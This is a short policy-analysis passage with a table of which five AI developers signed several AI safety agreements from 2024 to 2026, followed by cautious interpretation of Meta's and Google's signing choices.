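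The record of five developers across several agreements is more useful than any one list of names.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Hiroshima reporting, at its 2025 launch | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
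| xAI | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes | Not reported |

All five companies signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, which let each company write its own limits or controls. Only some of them signed the others. Meta's repeated absence suggests that it faces higher costs than its rivals or believes less in joint standards, but the table can't show which.

Google's choices don't fit a simple ranking by cost. It signed the European code, which a regulator uses to judge compliance with the law, but not the Paris call, which has no clear means of enforcement. The most likely reason is that signing the code made it easier for Google to meet an existing legal duty, while signing the call offers no comparable benefit. The call is still open to new signatories, so Google may simply not have signed yet.
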